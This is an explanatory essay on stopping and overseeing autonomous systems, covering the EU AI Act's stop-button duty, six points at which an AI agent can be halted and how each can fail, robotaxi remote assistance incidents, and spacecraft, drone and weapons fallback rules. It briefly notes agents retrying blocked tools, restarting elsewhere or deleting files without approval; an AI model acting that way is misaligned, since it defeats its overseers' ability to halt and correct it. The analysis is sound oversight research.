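The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require a way to stop an AI system. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build in this ability. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it and must suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so the rule would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent or email assistant.

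The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type, as The National Law Review reported that month.

Perez argues that the image of a stop button hides most of the problem. On an escalator, anyone can see the danger, press the button and be fairly sure that stopping is safe. An AI agent has at least six places where someone could stop it, often under the control of different companies:

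1. The provider can stop the model from producing output, but the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received.
2. The deployer can cut the agent's access to a tool, but the program may retry or use another tool.
3. The deployer or a cloud company can shut down the server that runs the program, but someone or something may start it again elsewhere.
4. The provider can shut off the servers that run the model, but actions already under way continue.
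5. A chip maker or regulator could in principle block the processors, but no law in force covers this.
6. A utility or data centre can cut the power, which may destroy the logs that investigators need.

None of these recalls an email or a payment that has already gone out. The Act doesn't define a "safe state", and Perez points out that whether an agent has reached one depends on where the halt took effect and what remained intact. If someone stops the bookkeeping agent's model after it has ordered a payment but before the program has sent it, the payment stays pending. The program may still send it an hour later, so a safe halt would also have to cancel or hold whatever is in the queue.

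The Act is also vague about who should press the button and on what evidence, and no public authority has the power to press it. Even so, it goes further than most rules. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system that is already running.

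Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls one of these places to maintain a working way to stop the agent there. This seems sensible, since when one company stops its part of the agent, another company's part can keep running. But the companies also need to coordinate, or one may halt the agent halfway through a change that another then has to repair.

### Is a stop that needs a connection enough?

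Suppose an AI system controls the pumps at an unstaffed waterworks, and its only stop button is in a control room 40 kilometres away, connected by a mobile network. If the network fails for an hour, pressing the button during that hour won't stop the pumps.

The provider could argue that this satisfies Article 14, which requires a button or a similar procedure and doesn't mention lost connections. The article also requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight measures, and no remote control works without a connection.

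The opposing argument seems stronger. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and the waterworks is still using it during the hour-long outage, when nobody can interrupt it. A short gap might be acceptable if little could go wrong in that time, but not if a tank could overflow within ten minutes. Courts have not settled the question because the duty doesn't apply yet.

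The provider could close the gap by putting a second button on site, but at an unstaffed plant someone would have to drive there to press it. It could also give the system a lease, meaning permission to run that expires unless renewed, and have the system move to a safe state on expiry. Perez describes chemical plants that commonly work in much the same way, with a loss of power or signal driving the process towards a safe state. Perez also discusses proposals to build renewable permissions into AI processors, and notes that their value depends on who decides whether to renew them and on what evidence.

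A lease arguably counts as a "similar procedure", because the overseer can halt the system by withholding renewal, even when no command gets through. It meets the rest of the requirement only if it leaves the system in a safe state. Switching off every pump at once might flood one part of the waterworks and leave a hospital without water, so the provider would have to work out in advance which pumps should stop, which should keep running and for how long. The Act already requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so they would be the natural place to tell the deployer how long the system runs after losing contact and what it does when that time is up.

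## What robotaxi records show about delayed and lost human help

Public records show what happens when human help for robotaxis is late, wrong or missing, but they are incomplete. They consist mainly of companies' letters to a US senator, official figures from one Saturday of disruption in San Francisco, and a federal investigation of a car that drove past a school bus.

### Advice from a pool of agents

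In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies with self-driving cars or trucks how people help the vehicles remotely. All seven use remote assistance, in which a person sends advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the specialists who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its agents wait in a pool until a car requests help and don't follow any particular car.

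According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a request goes through these steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
3. The agent sends back a fact or a suggested path. Meanwhile the car stays in control, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers.
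4. The car compares a suggested path with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one example, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Half of the agents are in the United States and half are in the Philippines. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the police.

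A car that makes a wrong decision with high confidence doesn't request help, and people may miss the error because nobody watches the cars continuously. Coding agents that delete files without requesting approval have the same weakness.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on the rate. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds of an agent's time and all 70 agents were always busy, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be well below that to keep queues short.

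Some companies let operators move a car as well as give it advice. Tesla's operators can drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Network latency and response time

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the letter, says the connection to its agents is as fast as the blink of an eye. The median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures cover only the time a message spends travelling. The total response time also includes the other steps of oversight delay, such as the wait for a free agent. Waymo says the average total is "a matter of seconds" but gives no exact figure.

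If an answer takes 10 seconds in total, sending the request and the reply takes 0.3 seconds of that for an agent in Michigan and 0.5 seconds for one in the Philippines. Moving every agent to the United States would therefore shorten the slower answers by only 2%.

Most of the public debate has nevertheless been about latency. The table gives the one-way latency figures collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies.

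| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | not given |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office argues that the spread is itself a sign of risk, because each company has set its own threshold. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which roughly agrees with the joystick experiments described earlier. That limit is relevant to Tesla's operators when they take control, but it has little relevance to an agent who answers a question while the car drives itself. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for that kind of work.

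No company published a worst-case response time, which would be much more useful than an average. Rare long waits may barely change the average. If a million requests each take 10 seconds and another 1,600 each take 10 minutes, the average is still just under 11 seconds.

Advice can also go out of date while the human agent is thinking. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands. Zoox told him that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, including when the human had seen an outdated picture. Both safeguards resemble the freshness checks for stale approvals, but neither company explained how its check works.

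Waymo also withheld its internal procedures and details of any crashes or near misses in which remote advice played a part. Tesla's letter did not answer the questions on either subject. Motional was the only company to state plainly that no such crash or near miss had occurred in its operations.

### Pulling over without help

The companies mainly respond to concerns about delay by saying that a car can stay safe without human help. If a Waymo car can't keep a stable connection, it is designed to find a safe place and pull over. Aurora's trucks are supposed to do something similar, such as leaving the freeway, if a specialist doesn't respond for any reason. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition.

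Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can reach such a state without guidance. The assumption is weakest when a car has requested help. It usually does so because it can't determine what is safe to do next, so it may not be able to determine how to pull over safely either. A car that requested help to determine whether a van ahead is parked or waiting can probably still reach the kerb, but one surrounded by traffic cones or facing a jammed junction may have to stay where it is.

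Motional says its cars move to a safe position or remain in one, and that it may send someone to the car if an agent can't resolve the situation remotely. Stopping in a traffic lane may be the least risky option for the passenger, but it can block an ambulance.

Driverless cars have been stopping in traffic lanes for years. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a January 2023 letter from San Francisco's transportation authority describing unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought the emergency calls it knew of covered only a fraction of these stops, because many happened late at night, when few people were around to report them. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle near Redwood City got stuck close to a grass fire and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer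 needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asked a human agent to confirm that it was making the safest choice. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these requests out of caution when its service was young, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

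This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. Confirmation requests spiked and a backlog formed, as in the earlier calculation of a surge. Some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

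The California State Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

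Cortese's office says about 1,500 vehicles stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. One car can stop many times, and 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's fleet across six cities.

The figures also don't show how many of the 1,593 stops were due to slow answers. Some cars may have been stuck in the same traffic jams as other vehicles. But Waymo names the backlog as a contributing cause, and it could still direct the fleet to park, so the shortage seems to have been of people's time, not network connections.

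Faster answers from remote agents might not have cleared every street. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if each request goes to whichever agent is available and nobody is responsible for the whole junction.

Waymo's main technical change was to reduce how often its cars request help, through a software update that gives them information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. Reducing requests is cheaper than keeping hundreds of extra agents for rare surges, and it removes the cause of so many simultaneous requests. Whether it is safe depends on how often agents answered that the car should not go, which Waymo hasn't published.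 The requests mainly added delay if agents almost always confirmed the car's choice, but if agents regularly prevented mistakes, those mistakes will now happen unless the software has improved enough to avoid them.

A later recall suggests that a car needs to detect more than a power outage. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they had trouble with junctions controlled this way. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive off while an officer is holding traffic back.

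Fixing dark signals also doesn't address other events that affect many cars at once. In spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis halted in Wuhan, China. What the stoppage shows about human help depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the number of halted cars. If the cars lost their link and stopped as designed, the fallback created the obstruction. If the driving software or a central server failed, even a fully staffed control room might have been unable to move them. The case would resemble San Francisco only if the cars were waiting for answers.

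Zoox described another way to prevent a backlog. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis works best if it starts early, because refusing new passengers won't shorten the queue much once hundreds of cars are waiting at dark signals.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

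A fast answer can do harm too. In Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came towards a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait on a road like this one, which has no divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out what happened next:

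1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars passed the bus from behind.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Without the answer, the car might have stayed where it was, which would have been both legal and safe.

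The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office presents this case as a reason for doubt. The case does disprove that broad claim, but Waymo also made a narrower one in its letter, that its cars are designed to refuse an unsafe path. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, and the way past the bus was probably clear of obstacles. But in the Austin case the agent answered a factual question rather than suggesting a path. The car had sent the question because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The ability to reject advice therefore protects best against collisions, and much less against a wrong answer that makes an illegal or dangerous manoeuvre look permissible.

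Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither looks like a good explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so "No" was wrong when the car acted on it. The NTSB hasn't said what the agent could see or why they answered "No".

A safer design would be more cautious about acting on a "no" than a "yes", because a mistaken "no" could lead the car to hit a child, while a mistaken "yes" would delay it by perhaps a minute. The software could require a second agent to confirm any "no", or keep the car waiting for as long as its own cameras detect something that might be a stop arm. Keeping the car waiting seems more valuable, because two agents looking at the same unclear picture could make the same mistake.

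One incident can't show how often remote advice is wrong, or whether advice makes the cars safer overall. Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, but how many involved a remote agent isn't public. Waymo replied that none had led to a collision and that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so human drivers set a low standard, but a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

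The federal response has focused on the software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for an update meant to stop them passing school buses. It had finished installing the update on 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that most reported incidents happened after that date, and in November 2026 it began to examine whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles. The timing doesn't show that the update made the cars worse, because the period after the update was much longer than the period between the first reports and the update. But a software update won't prevent a repeat of the January incident unless it changes when a car requests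 human help or how it uses the answer.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB has also begun looking at another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

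### The case for regulating remote help

Markey's office wants federal standards for remote assistance, since none exist. It argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without knowing how often people help them, and that agents who influence driving on US roads should know US traffic rules. It also considers overseas centres a security risk, because foreign laws may apply to them. Cortese, a California state senator, argues that firefighters and police can't wait for remote staff who may each be responsible for dozens of vehicles.

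The companies reply that the car is the driver and is safe without help. Waymo adds that the number of help requests is a poor measure of performance, partly because its cars send some requests when they could proceed without help. Waymo also considers the number a trade secret.

Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, because a company could halve it by making its cars either more capable or more reckless. That is a reason to publish better measures alongside it, such as the share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds, the share of answers that are wrong, and how often a car without an answer stops in a traffic lane. These measures would reveal little about how the driving software works.

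The claim that cars are safe without human help is plausible for avoiding collisions, because a car has to react in fractions of a second, before a remote person could respond. The claim doesn't cover a car that stops without hitting anything but blocks a fire station.

An early version of Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would have required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, or 1,000 people on duty instead of 70 for a fleet of 3,000. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often vehicles need help. The objection seems right, because a fixed ratio would be wasteful for cars that rarely need help and would not reward a company for reducing that need. It also would not guarantee quick answers if every car needed help at once.

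### California's rules and what they leave out

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. A company must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a voice link in the vehicle. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. If emergency officials close off an area electronically, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote assistants must have training and be able to immobilise a vehicle. These requirements apply to commercial services as well as to tests.

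These rules address the dispatcher's 53-minute hold but not the cars that were waiting at the same time, because the 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not requests from vehicles. A company could answer every dispatcher promptly and still leave hundreds of cars without advice. The two-minute rule works only if the company can reach its cars.

The state now also requires companies to report immobilisations, but a stop meets the definition only if the vehicle can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 15 minutes while it waits for advice and then drives away doesn't meet it. Many of the stops in the blackout may not have met it either, since the California State Assembly paper notes that the cars eventually completed their trips.

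SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises the law's main duties. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If a failure across the fleet could block traffic or emergency services, they must immediately tell local authorities where the affected vehicles are, and send technicians to any that can't be recovered remotely.

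The capacity requirement comes closest to addressing the backlog in San Francisco, but it covers communications rather than staffing. A network that can carry 1,000 video feeds doesn't help much if only 70 people are watching them. A company might also keep the maximum low by limiting how many sessions it allows at once, unless the detailed rules prevent this.

The duty to notify could create a queue for the people who need to clear the streets, like the one Waymo's agents faced. In June, the bill's definition of a fleetwide emergency covered any event that might affect several vehicles. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that notices about minor incidents could overload dispatchers.

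The law largely leaves unchanged where remote staff may work. It requires remote drivers to be in the United States, and an earlier version, described by the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, also required this of remote assistants. Waymo's staff in the Philippines can continue working there because they give advice and don't drive. The state also accepts their foreign driving licences.

Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. The new requirements include licensing and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set how many vehicles each may support (Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, 2026). Markey plans a federal bill that would force companies to disclose how often people help their cars,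 and he wants NHTSA to examine remote assistance (etn.se, *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*).

California may get useful data sooner. Once SB 1246 takes effect, companies must report quarterly on obstructions and their responses to fleetwide failures, and the state must publish summary statistics. If "obstruction" includes a car that eventually drives away, those statistics could show for the first time how often robotaxis block streets while waiting for a human to answer.

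## What spacecraft, drones and vessels do when nobody can reach them

The people who build and run spacecraft, drones and vessels have to decide beforehand what each machine does when contact is late or lost. A technician can drive out to a stuck robotaxi if no remote answer comes, but not to a Mars rover, and most aircraft can't stop in mid-air to wait for instructions. Most of these machines contain little or no AI, but their designers have to choose a default action, just as the designers of AI agents do.

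### A plan for each Martian day

A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to reach Mars at its average distance of 225 million kilometres. In December 2025 the distance was 362 million kilometres and the signal took 20 minutes, so a question and its answer took at least 40. NASA's rover teams therefore don't steer live. They usually work in a daily cycle:

1. Late in the Martian day, the rover sends images and data about its condition, usually through an orbiter.
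2. During the Martian night, the team reviews them and writes the next plan.
3. In the Martian morning, the team sends the plan.
4. The rover carries it out alone and reports the results.

A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so a rover's schedule keeps shifting relative to its planners' working hours. When the rover's results would arrive after the planners' shift has ended, the team often plans two or more Martian days at once. It usually leaves a second drive out of these plans, because it would have to plan that drive without seeing where the first one ended.

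Human planners mark the Perseverance rover's route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software steers around obstacles. People choose the general route because AutoNav only has a view of the ground from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead.

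On 10 December 2025, the rover Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If the team had approved the route in 10-metre pieces, 24 waits of 40 minutes for signals to travel to Earth and back would have added 16 hours. Watching the drive and sending "stop" when something looked wrong would have been no better, because at that average speed the rover covers about 65 metres between sending a picture and receiving the reply.

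That drive and a 210-metre drive two days earlier were the first on another planet to follow routes planned by AI. The AI model, Anthropic's Claude, ran on Earth and never controlled the rover. As Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes, engineers gave the model data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then analysed orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

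Before sending the plan, the engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, which modelled over 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. The drivers adjusted it in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen showed the ripples more clearly.

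This correction is the most informative part of the test. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and an earlier rover, Spirit, got permanently stuck in it in 2009. A simulation can predict only the hazards in its terrain data, so a reviewer with a different source of information can catch hazards that more simulation might miss. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory gives the AI more credit. Its account describes a route made without human planners' input, from the same imagery and data that they use, and doesn't mention the adjustment.

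The engineers estimate that the AI will halve planning time. Two successful drives are too few to show how often a route planned by the AI would be dangerous. If the team uses the time saved to plan more drives, it will also have more routes to review. But waiting for approval adds little risk here, because a parked rover is safe.

About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for roughly two weeks because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt a command and a spacecraft might act on the garbled instruction. Beforehand, engineers give the rovers a simple set of tasks that doesn't include driving.

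### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

Other losses of contact come without warning. If a spacecraft's software detects a serious fault, such as a dangerously low battery, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode. The spacecraft stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun if it has any, and listens for instructions.

A spacecraft may not detect that its receiver has failed, because it also receives nothing when nobody is transmitting. Engineers therefore add a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If none arrives for a set time, often several days, the software treats the silence as an onboard fault and tries other equipment, such as a backup receiver, to restore contact. A command-loss timer differs in this way from a lease, which ends an AI agent's permission to act when it expires.

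The timer saved Voyager 2, though it began with a false alarm:

1. In spring 1978, the team was busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week.
2. On 5 April the timer ran out, and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver. That receiver had a fault of its own and could no longer follow changes in the signal's frequency, so commands from Earth didn't get through.
3. After 12 hours, the spacecraft switched back to its main receiver, which failed permanently about half an hour later.
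4. Nobody could now order the spacecraft to change receivers. The team waited a week until the timer ran out again and the spacecraft returned to the backup. On 13 April, engineers got a command through by calculating the exact frequency it could hear.

Voyager 2 went on to visit Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune using its backup receiver. Engineers also stored a simplified programme of observations on board so that the spacecraft could still do some science if the backup failed too.

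A longer timer reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real failure. A 30-day timer would have avoided the false alarm, but the team would have waited a month instead of a week for the spacecraft to switch after the main receiver failed. Either wait is tolerable for a spacecraft with years to go before its next planet, but an AI system that controls a chemical plant might have only minutes to respond.

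### When the safe state isn't safe

A bad command can make safe mode dangerous, as happened with the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter. In June 2006, engineers sent commands to correct a mismatch between the memories of its two computers, but wrote the data to the wrong addresses. Nobody noticed the error for five months. On 2 November, during a routine adjustment, a solar panel pushed against its mechanical stop and the orbiter went into safe mode.

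The orbiter then turned to a position that left one of its batteries in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the charging software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the current. Both batteries ran down, probably within about 12 hours. The June commands had also corrupted the antenna's pointing, so the orbiter couldn't send its status to Earth.

NASA's review board found that the safety response included no check that the orbiter's new position was thermally safe, and that the team had followed its procedures, but these were inadequate to catch such mistakes. One bad update had damaged both the solar panels' controls and the orbiter's means of calling for help, which the designers needed to fail independently. Software can fail in the same way. If an agent's fallback is to restore yesterday's backup, but a faulty setting has made it save backups to the folder it is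 deleting, it loses the backup along with the data.

An automatic reset can limit the harm from some bad commands. In July 2023, commands from Earth mistakenly turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from the planet and cut contact. The spacecraft was programmed to realign itself several times a year, next on 15 October. In early August, engineers reached it with a very powerful transmission. The signal took 18.5 hours each way, so they waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. Without the scheduled reset, the mission would have depended on that attempt or others like it.

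### Aircraft that lose their pilot

An uncrewed aircraft can't spend a week waiting for a timer, because it will run out of fuel. It also shares the sky with other aircraft. Aviation authorities therefore require a lost-link procedure, which tells the aircraft what to do if it loses contact with its pilot. For a large aircraft under air traffic control in the United States, the procedure typically works like this:

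1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a lost-link route into the aircraft's computer, and the authorities know the procedure.
2. If no signal from the pilot arrives for a set time, the aircraft starts the procedure. Its transponder, a radio device that identifies it on radar, can send the code 7400, which means that the control link is lost.
3. The aircraft flies to a chosen point and circles there while the pilot tries to reconnect.
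4. If the link doesn't return, the aircraft flies home and lands, or ends the flight at another place chosen in advance.

The pilot also contacts air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instructs its controllers to find out which procedure applies, make room for it, and treat any deviation from it as an emergency.

FAA guidance from 2008 allowed several methods of automatic recovery for drones that lost their control link, because it aimed to make their behaviour predictable. FAA flight permits have commonly required lost-link routes to avoid unexpected turns and altitude changes and to leave time to coordinate with controllers. European Union rules for several classes of small drone likewise require a "reliable and predictable" method of regaining the link or ending the flight in a way that reduces danger to others.

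Predictability matters because it reduces the airspace that controllers must keep clear when an aircraft loses its link. If the aircraft is flying at 200 km/h, ten minutes later it could be anywhere within 33 kilometres, an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. If the controller knows the route, it is enough to clear a corridor 10 kilometres wide and 33 kilometres long, or 330 square kilometres. Pilots in the rest of the area can carry on as normal.

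Suppose software on board finds a closer runway and turns towards it. That may be best for the aircraft alone, but the controller may have just sent a passenger plane that way to keep it clear of the aircraft's expected route. If the software still has a working radio, it could announce its new route. Otherwise, following the plan everyone expects is safer, even if that plan is mediocre. An AI agent that shares files with people is in a similar position. If it always stops at the same point and keeps unfinished work in a separate copy, its colleagues can work around it without asking.

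A fixed route becomes outdated if a storm moves in or the landing site closes, so the pilot has to update it while the link still works. The lost-link procedure also assumes that the aircraft can fly. In April 2006, the pilot of a US border patrol Predator B switched control from one console to another without first matching the lever positions, which cut off fuel to the engine. The crew then shut down their ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, which should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course. Without engine power, it kept descending and crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the crew used the procedure as a general rescue plan, although its designers had built it for a working aircraft.

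Sometimes the lost-link procedure doesn't start. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link to its operators, and a software fault prevented it from returning to base. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

### Two dozen boats without a link

Lost-link plans usually concern one machine, but one outage can cut off many. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off about two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels during a test off California. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on internal Navy documents, reports that the boats were left bobbing in the water and operations stopped for almost an hour.

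It doesn't explain whether the boats had stopped by design or had nothing further to do. Drifting for an hour is fairly harmless in a test area. In a busy shipping lane it could cause a collision, and in a war the enemy would have an hour to find the boats. A procedure that is sensible for one boat may also fail for 24. If each had instructions to return to the same point, they could all converge on it while nobody could direct them.

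In April 2025, four months before the August outage, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection during tests with uncrewed boats and flying drones because controlling several systems took so much data. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also faulted Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. Further tests had intermittent connection problems in the weeks before the August outage, and the causes of those problems weren't immediately clear.

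A second, independent satellite network would help in an outage, but when a link is overloaded, it may be enough to send less data. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shared link carries 100 megabits per second and each boat sends video at 8 megabits per second. Twelve boats fit, but 24 would need 192 megabits per second. If each sent only its position and condition, at 10 kilobits per second, all 24 would need about a quarter of a megabit per second. A fleet should therefore be able to drop its video automatically and keep some capacity free for stop commands.

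Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That view is reasonable if the boats can operate on their own for an hour, but much less convincing if they need constant direction. A test with one boat would not reveal the overload or the danger of 24 boats following the same fallback.

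### What US policy requires of weapons that lose contact

Designers of an armed machine also have to decide whether it may attack while nobody can reach it. US policy distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A drone could still finish an attack on a tank that its operator had chosen, but it couldn't choose and attack another target itself.

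Three senior officials could together approve weapons that the rule would otherwise have banned. The Department of Defense kept the rule when it amended the directive in May 2017, changing only titles and references. The rule does not appear in the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses contact | It must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
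| A weapon can't complete an attack within its limits | It ends the attack or seeks operator input before continuing | It ends the attack or obtains operator input before continuing |
| Limits that count | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| A supervised autonomous weapon defends an uncrewed vessel | Needs senior approval | Needs no senior approval if it targets only equipment |

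The 2012 directive already included the duty to end an attack or ask an operator, so that duty didn't replace the missing clause. The 2023 version is stricter in one respect, because it requires a weapon to "obtain" an operator's input rather than "seek" it. A jammed weapon could seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it can't obtain any, so it now has to end the attack. However, this duty applies only when a weapon can't keep within its limits, and a weapon that has lost contact may still be able to. Suppose the department has approved an autonomous weapon, and a commander sends it to hunt for radar stations for two hours within a 10-kilometre square. If an enemy jams its link after 20 minutes, it could go on choosing targets for another 100 minutes without breaking the rule.

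The practical change may be small for semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition still engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose its own targets when it loses contact would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive generally requires senior approval for a weapon with such a mode. But the definition depends on how the developer *intends* the weapon to work, whereas the old clause set a specific design requirement that testers could check by jamming the link and seeing whether the drone picked a new target. That requirement seems worth keeping even if the definition makes it partly redundant.

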